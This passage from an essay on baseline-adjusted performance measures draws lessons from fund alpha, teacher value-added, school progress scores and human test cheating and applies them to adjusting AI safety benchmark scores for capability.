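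Ang and colleagues then compared the active returns with ten known factors, including size, value, momentum and the difference between risky and safe bonds. Exposure to these factors explained about 70% of the active returns. The factors that caused most of the losses in 2008 reflected volatility and liquidity, meaning how easily investors can sell an asset. Both tend to pay a modest premium in ordinary years and cause large losses in a crisis.

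At least part of the managers' active return before the crisis was probably payment for bearing a risk that had not yet materialised. Ang and colleagues found that the fund's exposures before the crisis, combined with the factors' later returns, would have predicted much of the loss. A reviewer in 2007 could still reasonably have seen a small but real skill, because the active return up to the end of that year averaged 0.03% a month and was highly significant.

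They recommended moving the factors into the benchmark index, so that the country would decide how much of each risk to take and the managers would get neither credit for the premiums nor blame for the losses. They did not tell the fund to avoid these risks, which suit an investor that can wait decades for its money. Changing the benchmark in this way also changes who is held responsible for the results. If the managers chose the exposures themselves, the results are arguably theirs, and a baseline that removes those exposures also removes the effect of the managers' own choice.

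Nine years later, *A Review of Norges Bank's Active Management* (Dahlquist and Ødegaard, 2018) described the portfolio as "a mega index fund" whose absolute performance was still almost entirely due to the ministry's choice of index. It also listed factor investing among the ways the managers departed from the index, which suggests that at least some factor exposures were still outside it.

### Whether a rough baseline beats none

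Defenders of adjustment can accept nearly all of this and reply that unadjusted results are worse. In Jensen's study, the market alone explained most of the variation in funds' returns, and in New York's schools, controlling for one earlier test removed most of the forecast bias. Roll's critique does not justify comparing the raw returns of funds that take twice the market's risk with those of funds that take half of it.

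The reply is usually right, but not always. In the example of the northern and southern funds, raw returns correctly show a tie, while adjusting by either lopsided index makes one fund look better. A rough baseline helps only when it removes more error than it adds, which depends on how much the units differ in what it adjusts for. Market exposure varied so widely among Jensen's funds that even an index that misstated each alpha by a point would improve greatly on raw returns. Among funds with nearly identical betas, the same index could easily add more error than it removed.

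A fund with an alpha of −6% under every plausible baseline is probably bad. But an evaluator can't reliably rank managers whose alphas differ by only half a percentage point a year, because the choice of factors alone changed Wermers's industry average by more than that.

### Error in measuring the baseline

Evaluators can choose the right baseline and still measure it badly. A capability score contains some luck, because a model might have done better or worse on a different set of questions. If the luck is unrelated to real capability and to the safety result, it spreads the capability scores out without spreading the safety results, and this flattens the fitted line:

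fitted slope = true slope × reliability of the baseline

Reliability is the share of the variation in the baseline that is real rather than measurement error. Suppose safety results truly rise by 12.5 points for each step in capability, the slope in the earlier example of models A, B and C, and the capability score has a reliability of 0.8. The fitted slope will be 12.5 × 0.8, or 10.

A model with average capability scores 75 on the safety test. A model whose real capability is one step higher should score 87.5 without any special effort from its developer, but the fitted line predicts 85 on average. Its developer therefore gets 2.5 points it did not earn, while the developer of a model one step below average loses 2.5 points through no fault of its own. The 5-point gap between them is as large as Model B's residual.

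Testing more models doesn't help, because the fitted slope only gets closer to 10. The problem can't be seen in the residuals either. They still rise with real capability, but nobody can observe that directly, and fitting the line removes any linear relation between the residuals and the measured capability scores.

Averaging two equally reliable capability scores with independent errors raises the reliability to 0.89 and the fitted slope to 11.1, which reduces the unearned bonus to 1.4 points. An evaluator who knows the reliability can also divide the fitted slope by it to recover the true slope (10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5). But if the evaluator wrongly assumes a reliability of 0.7, the corrected slope is 14.3, and the more capable model loses 1.8 points that it deserved.

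In this case, the rough baseline is better than none. Raw scores would have given the more capable model a 12.5-point advantage, and the noisy adjustment removes 10 of those points.

Teacher models have the same problem. If last year's reading test was as noisy as the one Rothstein studied, its reliability is 0.86, and an assumed true slope of 0.8 would appear as 0.69. Now take a class whose pupils are really 0.5 SD above average. Individual pupils' luck largely cancels out in the class average, but the slope comes from individual pupils and is still too low. The class's teacher gets

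0.5 × (0.80 − 0.69) = 0.055 SD

without doing anything. A reading teacher one SD better than average raises scores by only about 0.10 SD, so the class itself supplies more than half of that advantage. Using several earlier tests shrinks the error, which may be one reason why forecast bias in New York fell when the model used earlier scores in both maths and English.

Funds that hold rarely traded assets benefit from a related error. The reported prices of these assets lag behind the market, so the funds' measured beta is too low. This makes their measured alpha too high in years when the market does well.

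### England's missing baseline

England's main progress measure for secondary schools, Progress 8, lost its baseline. It compares each pupil's results at 16, across eight subject slots, with the average for pupils who had similar results in national tests at 11. English and maths can count double, which makes ten units, so a pupil who finishes 5 points above that average is ahead by an average of half a grade per unit. A school's score is the average of its pupils' differences, and the national average is about zero.

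The government cancelled the tests for 11-year-olds in 2020 and 2021 because of the pandemic. Those pupils reached their final exams in 2025 and 2026, so the Department for Education could not calculate Progress 8 for either year, and it decided not to introduce a replacement. Parents can still see raw measures such as Attainment 8, the points total from which Progress 8 starts, but these favour schools whose pupils were already ahead when they arrived.

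Teachers had assessed the same children at seven, and those assessments could have served as the baseline. But they were less precise, and using them would have given secondary schools credit or blame for four years of primary schooling. The department's decision avoided that unfairness but left schools with difficult intakes without an official figure that accounts for their pupils' starting points. The tests resumed in 2022, so Progress 8 can return for the pupils who take their final exams in 2027.

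## Whether the residual is stable enough to rank anyone

A ranking is useful only if measuring again would produce roughly the same order. Adjusted scores usually give less stable rankings than the raw scores behind them, because subtracting a prediction removes much of the real variation in the scores but none of the noise, and it adds some noise from the baseline.

### How much reliability the subtraction costs

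If an evaluator rescales safety and capability scores so that each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the slope of the fitted line predicting safety from capability equals r, the correlation between the two scores. The residual is then the safety score minus r times the capability score. The line accounts for r² of the variance in safety scores, so the residuals have a variance of 1 − r².

The noise in each score has a variance of 1 minus that score's reliability. If the two scores' errors are independent, both end up in the residual, with the capability noise scaled by r²:

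error variance = (1 − safety reliability) + r² × (1 − capability reliability)

Dividing the error variance by 1 − r² gives the share of the residuals' variance that is noise, and subtracting this share from 1 gives

residual reliability = [safety reliability − r² × (2 − capability reliability)] ÷ (1 − r²)

The table assumes a reliability of 0.90 for the safety test and 0.95 for the capability score.

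| Correlation between safety and capability | Variance of residual | Error variance | Reliability of residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.84 | 0.108 | 0.87 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.118 | 0.82 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.132 | 0.63 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 | 0.141 | 0.26 |

The tests that most need adjusting therefore lose the most. In the *Safetywashing* data, ETHICS and TruthfulQA both correlated with capability at just over 0.8. Discrim-Eval, at 0.33, would lose very little but also needs adjusting less. These are rank correlations, so they match the table only approximately.

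A reliability of 0.63 is too low to rank most pairs of models with confidence. If raw safety scores have an SD of 10 points, the residuals at r = 0.8 have an SD of 6, and the error in each has an SD of about 3.6. Two models' residuals must then differ by about 10 points before an evaluator can be 95% confident that the difference is real. If the residuals are normally distributed, only about a quarter of pairs would differ by that much.

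The formula can underestimate how reliable the residual is. If a formatting fault lowers a model's results on both tests, the errors are correlated and the subtraction cancels part of them. The formula can also overestimate reliability, because it counts anything repeatable as real, including the capability left in the residual when a noisy baseline flattens the fitted line.

School data show a similar loss. Kane and Staiger, in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, compared fourth-grade maths results in North Carolina from one year to the next. Schools' average scores had a correlation of 0.77 with the following year's, but for average gains, meaning pupils' progress since third grade, the correlation was only 0.41. They attributed about 13% of the variation in average scores and about 39% of the variation in gains to influences that did not last.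 Some of the stability in average scores, however, comes from schools drawing their pupils from much the same families every year, rather than from school quality.

Improvements are even harder to measure. If a score were pure noise, each year's change would have a correlation of −0.5 with the next year's because of mean reversion. For changes in schools' average gains, the actual correlation was −0.45, which implies that 90% of the variation in those changes was temporary. By analogy, a year-to-year improvement in a developer's adjusted score could easily be due to luck.

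Noise also affects who ranks at the extremes. North Carolina honoured the 25 schools with the largest gains each year, and the smallest tenth of elementary schools were 23 times as likely to be honoured as the largest tenth. Small schools were also far more likely to get an assistance team for poor results. A few exceptional pupils can move a small school's average a long way in either direction. If an AI leaderboard tested some models on fewer questions, those models would probably be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking.

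### Teachers from one year to the next

*The Inter-Temporal Variability of Teacher Effect Estimates* (McCaffrey, Sass and colleagues, 2009) is the most detailed study of how stable teachers' scores are. It followed maths teachers in five large Florida districts and left out anyone with fewer than 15 tested pupils in a year. Correlations between one year's value-added and the next year's were mostly 0.2 to 0.5 in elementary schools and 0.3 to 0.7 in middle schools, where teachers usually have more pupils.

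About a third of the teachers in the top fifth were there again the following year, and about one in ten had dropped to the bottom fifth. Teachers who started in the bottom fifth moved up at similar rates. A district that paid a bonus to the top fifth each year would pay mostly different people each time, and teachers might reasonably conclude that the bonus depended on luck.

McCaffrey and colleagues split the variation in annual scores into three parts:

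annual score = lasting effect + change specific to that year + sampling error

Sampling error from the limited number of pupils accounted for 30% to 60% of the variation in teachers' value-added scores. Lasting teacher effects accounted for about half of the remainder in elementary schools and 70% in middle schools. The rest varied from year to year, which might reflect a real change in teaching, a disruptive child or a test that happened to match what the teacher had emphasised. Teachers' experience, training and qualifications explained very little of this yearly variation.

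Because of this split, a score based on enough pupils can accurately measure how a class did this year but still be a poor predictor of how the same teacher's class will do next year.

Low correlations also occur in jobs where employers measure output directly. McCaffrey and colleagues cite correlations of roughly 0.2 to 0.7 for salespeople, academics and baseball players over months or years, and many of these people receive performance pay. This is a fair answer to the claim that teaching is uniquely hard to measure, but it doesn't show that performance pay in the other professions goes to the right people.

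*What Are Error Rates for Classifying Teacher and School Performance*, by Peter Schochet and Hanley Chiang, estimates an error rate of about 35% with one year of data and 25% with three when a school system compares a teacher with the average. These errors include flagging a teacher who is truly average and overlooking one who is well above or below average. The figures do not mean that a third of all teachers get the wrong rating, since the system may have no reason to flag most of them.

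Changing the test can reorder teachers even within a single year. John Papay's *Different Tests, Different Answers* (2011) compared value-added estimates from three reading tests in a large urban district and found rank correlations between 0.15 and 0.58. Test timing and measurement error explained more of the disagreement than differences in content, which explained little. In Florida, McCaffrey and colleagues compared two maths tests given to the same pupils. Sampling error made up about 43% of the variation in scores on one test and 30% on the other, but neither test gave consistently more stable rankings across the districts.

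### Teachers who seem to make pupils taller

The height study mentioned earlier shows how much noise can look like a real teacher effect. Bitler and colleagues ran an ordinary value-added model on New York City fourth- and fifth-graders, with height in place of test scores. A fourth-grade teacher one SD above average appeared to add 0.22 SD to pupils' height, or about two-thirds of an inch. The same kind of model gave 0.29 SD for maths.

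Schools could have produced the height "effects" by putting taller children with certain teachers, but only about 10% showed any sign of grouping pupils by height. More than 60% seemed to group them by earlier maths scores. The correlation between teachers' height "effects" from one year to the next was also zero or slightly negative, compared with 0.44 to 0.59 for maths.

Bitler and colleagues then reassigned pupils to teachers at random 499 times. Teachers' apparent effects on height shrank to about 0.05 SD, so the chance mix of individual pupils explained only a small part of the original figure. The rest came from something that affected whole classes in a single year. School staff took the measurements, and an error on the day could have shifted the recorded heights of a whole class. Such errors are unlikely to be the full explanation, because a similar pattern appeared in a national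 survey that used trained assessors.

Ordinary shrinkage did not remove the false effects, because it counts only the luck of individual pupils as error and treats anything a class shares as the teacher's doing. A stricter version separates lasting effects from those of one class in one year. It multiplies the raw estimate by the following weight, where V is a variance:

V(lasting effects) ÷ [V(lasting effects) + V(one-year class effects) + V(pupils) ÷ number of pupils]

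Suppose teachers have no lasting effect, one-year class effects have a variance of 0.04, and differences between individual pupils have a variance of 0.40. With one class of 20 pupils, ordinary shrinkage multiplies the estimate by 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.40 ÷ 20), so two-thirds of a false effect remains. The stricter version multiplies it by zero. In the New York data, the stricter models reduced the apparent teacher effects on height to zero, while clear effects on maths and English remained. The version that Chetty and colleagues use left height effects of 0.03 to 0.06 SD, no more than chance would produce.

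The result is therefore awkward for many school districts and mildly reassuring for researchers. In Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?*, the researchers objected to claims that they had discredited value-added models altogether. They criticized districts for often using single-year models, which cannot separate lasting effects from passing ones. The stricter models need data from several years of classes and are slow to reflect a teacher's recent improvement.

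An AI evaluator with one result per model has the same problem as those districts. A prompt format that happens to suit one model can raise its scores on every question, just as a measurement error can raise a whole class's scores. Adding questions in the same format would make the result look more precise without removing the advantage.

### One year compared with a career

Defenders of value-added have a good reply to the low year-to-year correlations. Staiger and Kane (2013), in *Making Decisions with Imprecise Performance Measures*, point out that a principal deciding whether to keep a teacher cares about the teacher's performance over their future career, which next year's score measures only noisily. One year's score must correlate more strongly with the teacher's true long-run effect than with another year's score, because the second score adds its own noise.

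If each year's score is a constant long-run effect plus independent noise, then

year-to-year correlation = V(long-run effect) ÷ [V(long-run effect) + V(noise)]

and the correlation between one year and the long-run effect is the square root of this. A year-to-year correlation of 0.36 becomes 0.6. Staiger and Kane checked the rule in three districts where they had six to nine years of scores for each teacher. For maths in one district, the year-to-year correlation was 0.42, which implies 0.65 for a career, and the observed figure was also 0.65. Across districts and subjects the observed figures ran from 0.55 to 0.78.

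A teacher's career average includes the year used to predict it, which raises the observed correlation and makes the check less independent than it looks. The rule also treats any lasting bias as part of the teacher's long-run effect, so it measures how well one year predicts a teacher's future scores, which may differ from the teacher's future effect on pupils.

Still, one year's score helps predict later ones. In the same district, 55% of the maths teachers in the bottom quarter in a single year were in the bottom quarter over their careers, and 18% were above average. Of those in the bottom 3% in a single year, only 7% were above average over their careers.

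Staiger and Kane also argue that a principal is always choosing between the current teacher and a likely replacement, so a district shouldn't wait to act until a teacher is statistically significantly worse than average. Under that standard, even a typical teacher in the bottom 1% on one year's data would be safe. Over their careers, teachers in the bottom quarter averaged about −0.10 SD, while a typical novice starts at −0.06 to −0.08 and then improves. Replacing the bottom quarter would therefore help pupils on average, even though the district would lose some good teachers.

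This works only if the district can find replacements, and the gains are likely to be modest even with perfect measurement. McCaffrey and colleagues calculated that keeping only the best three-fifths of teachers would raise average effectiveness by about 0.04 SD if a district could measure lasting effects perfectly. Using one year of elementary school scores instead would lose about 47% of that gain.

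The reply carries over to AI only in part. Someone choosing between two models also needs to pick the one that is probably better, and can sensibly do so on evidence that falls short of statistical significance. But the square-root rule depends on a stable trait. A teacher usually changes little from one year to the next, while a developer may replace a model within months. One model's residual would then predict the next one's only if the score reflects something lasting about the developer, such as its training methods.

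### Funds that stay ahead

Fund investors have looked for lasting skill for much longer, with less success. In 1997 Mark Carhart, who added the momentum factor described earlier, found that expenses and momentum explained most of why last year's best funds often did well again. Some of these funds happened to hold shares that had recently risen, and such shares tend to keep rising for a while. After adjusting for momentum and expenses, Carhart found little persistence in performance except among the worst funds, which continued to do badly.

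Among thousands of funds, a few will have excellent records by chance, so a high alpha is weak evidence of skill. Fama and French's *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (2010) estimated how widely alphas would vary by luck alone. Fama and French subtracted each fund's estimated alpha from its returns, to simulate funds without skill, and then drew months at random many times. After costs, few real funds did well enough to suggest that their managers could earn back their fees. Before costs, alphas were somewhat more extreme at both ends than luck alone would produce.

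This kind of test can show that some managers have skill without showing which ones, because the top of the ranking includes both lucky and skilled managers.

S&P Dow Jones Indices regularly reports how many funds stay near the top. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues tracked the large-company funds that were in the top half in 2021. Only 4.5% (15 funds) stayed there in each of the next four years, compared with the 6.25% (21 funds) expected if every year were a coin toss. They treat this as evidence that outperformance is mostly luck.

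Their other figures show that in every other category of US share fund, more funds stayed in the top half over the same five years than chance would predict, including 8.2% of medium-company funds and 9.8% of small-company funds. Over the three years to 2025, 49% of top-half large-company funds stayed there, about twice the 25% expected by chance. S&P Dow Jones Indices' *Europe Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025* shows 16% of share funds staying in the top half for five years.

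Some of the US results are too extreme to be luck. Among large-company funds, 49% of those in the bottom quarter for 2020–22 were in the top quarter for 2023–25, compared with 6% of those that started in the top quarter. The scorecard ranks funds' returns against those of their peers and does not calculate alpha, so the reversal probably happened because one style of investing did well in the earlier period and another in the later one. These reversals, like the runs of success, may reflect what the funds held more than how well their managers chose. The scorecard is good evidence that investors should not chase past returns, but it is an imprecise test of whether alpha lasts.

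### How skill can exist without lasting alpha

Jonathan Berk and Richard Green argued in 2004 that alpha should disappear even when managers are skilled. Investors notice a good manager and send money. Because large purchases push prices up, the manager can put only some of it into the best ideas and puts the rest into weaker ones. Returns fall until investors expect to do no better than with an index fund.

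The model they used makes alpha before fees fall as the fund grows:

alpha before fees = a − b × money under active management

where a is the return on the manager's very best idea and b is how quickly returns decline. Take two invented managers who both charge 1% and invest everything actively. For both, alpha falls by one percentage point for every $100 million. The better manager has an a of 4% and the other an a of 2%. Investors keep adding money until alpha before fees equals the fee, which happens at $300 million for the better manager and $100 million for the other. Both funds now have an alpha of 1% before fees and zero after, so a ranking by alpha would call them equal.

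Berk and van Binsbergen (2013), in *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry*, propose measuring skill in dollars instead:

dollar value added = fund size × (return before fees − benchmark return)

This gives $3 million a year for the better manager and $1 million for the other. Their real example is Peter Lynch, who ran Fidelity's Magellan fund. In his first five years, the fund beat its benchmark by 2% a month before fees, on average assets of about $40 million. In his last five, the margin was 0.2% a month on assets that grew past $10 billion. In dollars, the fund's gain over its benchmark rose from less than $1 million a month to more than $20 million, though someone looking only at alpha might think Lynch's luck had run out.

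Berk and van Binsbergen applied the measure to nearly 6,000 funds, using Vanguard's index funds as the benchmark because investors could have bought them at the time. The average fund added about $140,000 a month, but the median fund lost $20,000, and 57% of funds had negative estimates. Investors had placed most of their money with the funds that did well.

They also found that differences in added value persisted. They sorted funds into tenths by how consistently each had added value, then tracked them over later periods of three to ten years. The top tenth beat the bottom tenth in 54% to 62% of months, depending on the period, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is good evidence that some skill lasts, but the margin is thin for ranking individual managers.

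The argument has limits. It predicts that funds' alpha after fees will be about zero, but Jensen found an average of −1.1% a year. Berk and van Binsbergen get an average close to zero with the Vanguard benchmark, so the theory's success depends partly on the choice of benchmark. Also, about half of the average fund's added value came from spreading investors' money across many assets, which a cheap index fund also does. Funds that do badly year after year should not survive if investors are as alert as the theory assumes.

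A fund's alpha can fall because investors have recognised its manager's skill. The same seems unlikely to happen to safety scores, since a model does not become less safe on a fixed test when more people use it. Popularity would therefore not explain why a developer's adjusted scores fluctuated from year to year.

### What averaging and shrinkage can repair

Averaging helps when the noise in each measurement is independent. If one score has reliability R, the average of k such scores has a reliability of

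k × R ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × R]

The Florida results follow this closely. McCaffrey and colleagues report the share of variation that reflects lasting differences between teachers:

| Years averaged | Elementary teachers | Middle school teachers |
|---|---|---|
| One | about 0.29 | about 0.39 |
| Two | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Three | 0.55 | 0.66 |

The second year adds more than the third. In the AI example with a correlation of 0.8, averaging four complete repeats of both tests would raise the residual's reliability from 0.63 to 0.87, the same as a single measurement gives when the correlation is 0.4. An evaluator can rerun the tests in an afternoon, whereas a school has to wait for another year's class. But the repeats need new questions and varied settings. Rerunning the same questions averages out randomness in the model's answers but not luck in the choice of questions.

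Averaging over time has another drawback. A teacher's old scores still count for years after the teacher improves, and a developer that fixes a safety problem would face the same problem if its score included earlier models. Kane and Staiger favour weights that depend on how noisy each year is and how quickly real performance changes. For schools, such weights more than doubled the share of later variation that past scores could predict, compared with using a single year. Plain averages usually achieved more than half of that improvement.

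Shrinkage is most useful when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose one model has a residual of +6 with a reliability of 0.4, and another has +4 with a reliability of 0.8. After shrinkage they score +2.4 and +3.2, so the model with the more reliable score now ranks higher. Shrinkage would have kept many of North Carolina's small schools off the list of winners. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinkage pulls them closer together but doesn't change their order.

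Neither remedy removes a bias that recurs every time, and such a bias can make scores more stable. Unadjusted class averages would be very stable, because the same teachers tend to get similar pupils each year. In Florida, the model with the highest year-to-year correlations adjusted for a single earlier test with a fitted slope. McCaffrey and colleagues suspected that some of its extra stability came from certain teachers always getting stronger pupils, because the true differences between teachers don't depend on the model. That inference is uncertain, because the models with a slope fixed at 1 could have obscured real differences. But McCaffrey and colleagues seem right to warn that once a district averages two years of scores, bias is likely to be a bigger worry than instability.

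## How adjusted scores were gamed in schools and finance

Sorting and noise distort scores even when nobody is trying to influence them. Once pay or jobs depend on a score, people have a reason to try, and they can raise a residual without doing better work. A teacher can inflate this year's results, and a school can lower the earlier results used to predict them. A fund can compare itself with an index that did badly, or take risks that its beta doesn't measure.

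### Inflated test results in Chicago and Atlanta

The simplest method is to correct pupils' answer sheets. A teacher who raises a class's average by 0.30 SD this way raises their own value-added score by the same amount. The false results then become the next teacher's baseline. If the slope on prior scores is 0.7, the prediction for the next teacher's class is 0.21 SD too high, and that teacher's value-added score is 0.21 SD lower than it would be if no one had cheated.

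The best estimate of how often teachers cheat comes from Chicago, where the stakes in the 1990s depended on unadjusted test scores. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2002) examined every answer that pupils in grades 3 to 7 gave on the city's annual test from 1993 to 2000. They looked for two signs of cheating in each class. The first was a jump in scores followed by a stall or fall the next year, as expected when the same pupils take the test without help. The second was an unusual pattern of answers. Careless teachers who cheat fill in the same block of answers on many sheets. More careful ones change answers to scattered questions, but classmates' answers then agree more than they should, and some pupils get hard questions right while missing easy ones.

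Either feature can occur innocently, so Jacob and Levitt estimated how many honest classes would show both. In its simplest form, the calculation is

minimum number of cheating classes = classes with both features − N × S × A

where N is the number of classes, S is the share of classes with ordinary answers whose scores jump and then stall, and A is the share of classes with ordinary score changes whose answers look odd. Suppose there are 1,000 classes, and S and A are both 5%. Chance alone would give both features to 2.5 classes. If 40 classes have both, cheating probably explains at least 37 of them. The real calculation also allowed for a natural correlation between the two features.

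Jacob and Levitt found cheating in about 200 classes a year, or 4% to 5% of their sample. The true figure is probably higher, because their method would miss a teacher who gave pupils extra time, and it failed to detect many moderate cases when they tested it on answer sheets they had altered themselves.

The estimate assumes that, without cheating, the cheating classes would have looked like the rest, which nobody can observe directly. But the pattern of cases fits cheating well. In 1996 the city began putting schools with low reading scores on probation and holding back pupils who missed a minimum score. Suspicious results then rose sharply in classes with many low-achieving pupils, but not in average or stronger ones. They were also rarer in mixed-grade classrooms, where teachers had to give two different tests at once.

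The method got a much tougher test in 2002, when Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's schools, invited the two economists to help choose classes for a retest. Specially trained staff gave pupils a different version of the test three to four weeks after the first and guarded the answer sheets closely. Of the 117 retested classes, 76 were suspected of cheating and the rest served as a comparison. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) reports the changes in reading scores, on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 points a year.

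| Reason for choosing the class | Average change on the retest |
|---|---|
| Odd answers and an unusually large gain | −16.2 |
| Odd answers without an unusually large gain | −8.8 |
| Anonymous tip | −6.8 |
| Large gain with ordinary answers | Slight rise |
| Random choice (reading and maths combined) | −2.3 |

The most suspicious classes lost more than a year's progress when they were retested within a month. Pupils may have tried less hard because the retest did not count, but the comparison classes had the same reason to and lost little or nothing. The retest also protected honest teachers by confirming the large gains of classes with ordinary answers. The maths results were similar but less clear-cut.

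Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade in which the district had disciplined anyone for cheating on this test. This time the district investigated 29 classrooms, and according to the Chicago Maroon, the University of Chicago's student newspaper, it fired six teachers and reprimanded three principals. The retests were effective at catching cheats, but it is less certain that they deterred others, because the budget covered at most 120 classes a year, including the comparison classes.

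Cheating in Atlanta was more organised. Georgia's investigators reported in 2011 that educators had cheated at 44 of the 56 schools they examined, and they named 178 people. An early clue was the number of wrong answers that someone had erased and corrected. The district based its schools' targets on earlier results, so inflated scores in one year made the next year's targets harder to reach honestly. A jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering in 2015.

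Tighter control of the test itself also seems to help. *Myths of Official Measurement* (Singh and Berg, 2024) compared the same pupils' answers to the same questions on official and independent tests in the Indian state of Madhya Pradesh. Achievement looked twice as high in the official data. Within the same schools, the gap was smaller in grades that used several versions of the test booklet and outside graders.

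### Low marks at age seven in England

A school can benefit from low baseline scores. For years, England judged primary schools partly on pupils' progress between the ages of seven and 11. Outside markers graded the tests at age seven until 2003, when schools began to assess their own pupils.

Most English children attend one primary school from age four to 11, and a low mark at seven makes their later progress at that school look better. Some attend an infant school until seven and then move to a junior school. An infant school's record ends at seven, so it benefits from high marks.

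FFT Education Datalab's *We worry about teachers inflating results* (2015) compared separate infant and junior schools with primary schools that taught both age groups. While outsiders marked the tests, infant schools scored only slightly higher than primary schools. After 2003 the gap widened, mainly because marks in primary schools fell. Infant schools looked unusually effective for pupils aged five to seven, but this advantage faded when they became part of a primary school. From age five to 11, pupils who moved from an infant to a junior school made about as much progress as pupils who stayed at one school.

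Incentives explain the pattern better than real differences in quality, since it would be a strange coincidence if infant schools were excellent, junior schools were poor and the two always cancelled out. Teachers were making subjective judgements about young children, knowing that the results would affect their school a few years later. Rebecca Allen, who ran Education Datalab, did not think this was like the American cases in which adults erase answers. In Tes' *Are schools altering results* (2015), she said that teachers had probably skewed their judgements without instructions from their headteachers, and that some schools had probably not done it at all.

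The gap may have other explanations. It was widest for the top mark, and teachers who also work with older pupils may have a stricter idea of what deserves that mark. A headteacher told Tes that deliberately low marks would make no sense, because inspectors would notice poor progress in the years before seven.

Infant schools may also have marked their pupils generously. In 2007, 13% of infant-school pupils reached the top level at seven, compared with 8% in primary schools, yet the two groups did about equally well in exams at 16, according to FFT Education Datalab's *Why do pupils who went to infant and first schools appear to under-perform at Key Stage 4?* (2018). The gap at seven could reflect generous marking in infant schools or harsh marking in primary schools. Either way, junior schools are at a disadvantage, because their pupils arrive with higher recorded marks than similar pupils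 at primary schools. At 11, primary schools had a one-point advantage over junior and middle schools in reading and maths, but more than half of that advantage disappeared when Datalab used assessments from age five as the baseline.

The government had already planned to move the baseline to reception, the year children start school at four or five. Before doing so, it ran an experiment, described in the Department for Education's *Reception baseline research* (2015). Researchers told 78 randomly chosen schools that the results would help to hold schools to account, and told another 75 that the test was only for teaching and learning. Pupils in the first group averaged 61.8 marks, 4.2% below the second group's average of 64.5.

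Children in the same school tend to score alike, so 5,368 pupils provide much less information than 5,368 independent scores would. After allowing for this, the 95% margin of error was ±3.5 points, so the difference of 2.7 points was not statistically significant. Outside staff later retested 250 pupils. If the first group of schools had marked their pupils 2.7 points too low, those pupils should have appeared to gain about 2.7 points more than the others, but they gained only 0.6 more. This is weak evidence against a large effect, and the schools had volunteered and faced no real consequences.

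Schools noticed the incentive. Schools Week's *New evidence suggests schools may game reception baselines* reports a survey in which 27% of respondents said they would definitely hold the new assessment earlier than their existing one. Testing children before they have settled in lowers the baseline, even if every answer is marked correctly.

The first version of the reception baseline, which let schools choose among several suppliers, failed. In *Primary assessment in England* (2017), the Department for Education announced a second version from a single supplier and promised to make the assessments at age seven optional once the new baseline was established. The change would reduce reliance on teachers' marks at seven and also give primary schools credit for the first three years of teaching, which the old measure left out.

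This left no fair baseline for junior schools. Keeping the assessments at age seven for only some schools would have been unpopular, and measuring from reception would have judged junior schools on years when other schools taught their pupils. In *Measuring progress in primary schools*, the Department for Education decided in 2018 that junior and middle schools would eventually have no official progress measure and would present their own evidence.

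The reception assessment has been compulsory since 2021, and the Department for Education's *Reception baseline assessment* says the first progress scores based on it will appear in the summer of 2028. Children must take it within six weeks of starting reception. They answer some questions on a touchscreen, and the system marks some answers automatically, but staff mark others, according to the department's *2026 reception baseline assessment*. Norfolk County Council's *Statutory Assessments Administration* says schools receive a short description of each child but no scores, so a school can't easily check whether it has kept its baseline low.

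These rules limit the opportunity for gaming, but a primary school still gains if its pupils do badly at the start. Tes' *Baseline 'incentivises schools to do badly'* reports a further worry from the MP Lucy Powell that a primary school with a nursery has less reason to prepare its children well for reception. Marking rules wouldn't prevent that, because the low scores would be accurate. Nobody can judge how well the new baseline works until the first progress scores arrive. The best evidence that a defence can work is still the small gap between infant and primary schools when outsiders marked the tests.

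### Funds that change their benchmark index

A US fund can change the index it compares its past returns with. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, requires a fund to show its past returns beside those of a suitable index. If the fund picks a new index, it can compare its past returns with the new index's returns over the same period. It must also show the former index for one year, but can then drop it.

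For *Moving the Goalposts* (2025), finance professors Mullally and Rossi collected these choices by hand from funds' prospectuses. Of the 2,870 funds they followed between 2006 and 2018, 1,050 changed their indexes at least once. They gave the main figures in *How Mutual Funds Change Benchmarks to Manipulate Performance*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An earlier version of the study, summarised in Advisor Perspectives' *How Mutual Funds Mislead Investors* (2021), found that 454 of 766 index additions were not the best match for the fund's style.

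| Period before the change | Added indexes' return minus that of the fund's existing indexes | Poorly matched indexes' return minus that of the best-matched style |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −0.83 points | −1.39 points |
| 5 years | −2.39 points | −6.51 points |
| 10 years | −4.81 points | −8.83 points |

A fund that trailed its old index by 4 points over ten years would therefore appear to have beaten a typical new one by 0.8 points. The 4.81-point difference between the indexes is only about half a point a year, but that is close to the 0.71 points a year that Wermers credited to stock-picking.

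When funds changed indexes, they favoured ones with low past returns more consistently than honest changes should. Funds can have honest reasons to change indexes, such as a new strategy, and evaluators can disagree in good faith about which index is right. The funds most likely to change indexes charged high fees, had performed poorly or were sold through brokers, and they continued to underperform their peers.

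Changing indexes seems to have misled investors. Funds that did so attracted about $70 million more over the next five years than funds that did not. Some of that money might have come anyway, for instance because brokers were promoting the funds. But earlier evidence supports the same conclusion. *Performance evaluation and self-designated benchmark indexes in the mutual fund industry* (Sensoy, 2009) found that almost a third of diversified US share funds named an index that did not match their style. Investors still responded to how funds did against the named index, even after Sensoy controlled for better measures of performance.

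Competition has reduced the mismatch. *Self-Declared Benchmarks* (Basilico, 2024) summarises a study which found that funds with a mismatched index held 45% of assets in 2008 and 27% in 2020, mainly because specialised funds switched to indexes that suited them. Large institutional investors and rival funds both pressed managers to switch. The same study found no performance bias from mismatched indexes among broad funds. A ban on changing indexes would also prevent changes that make comparisons fairer.

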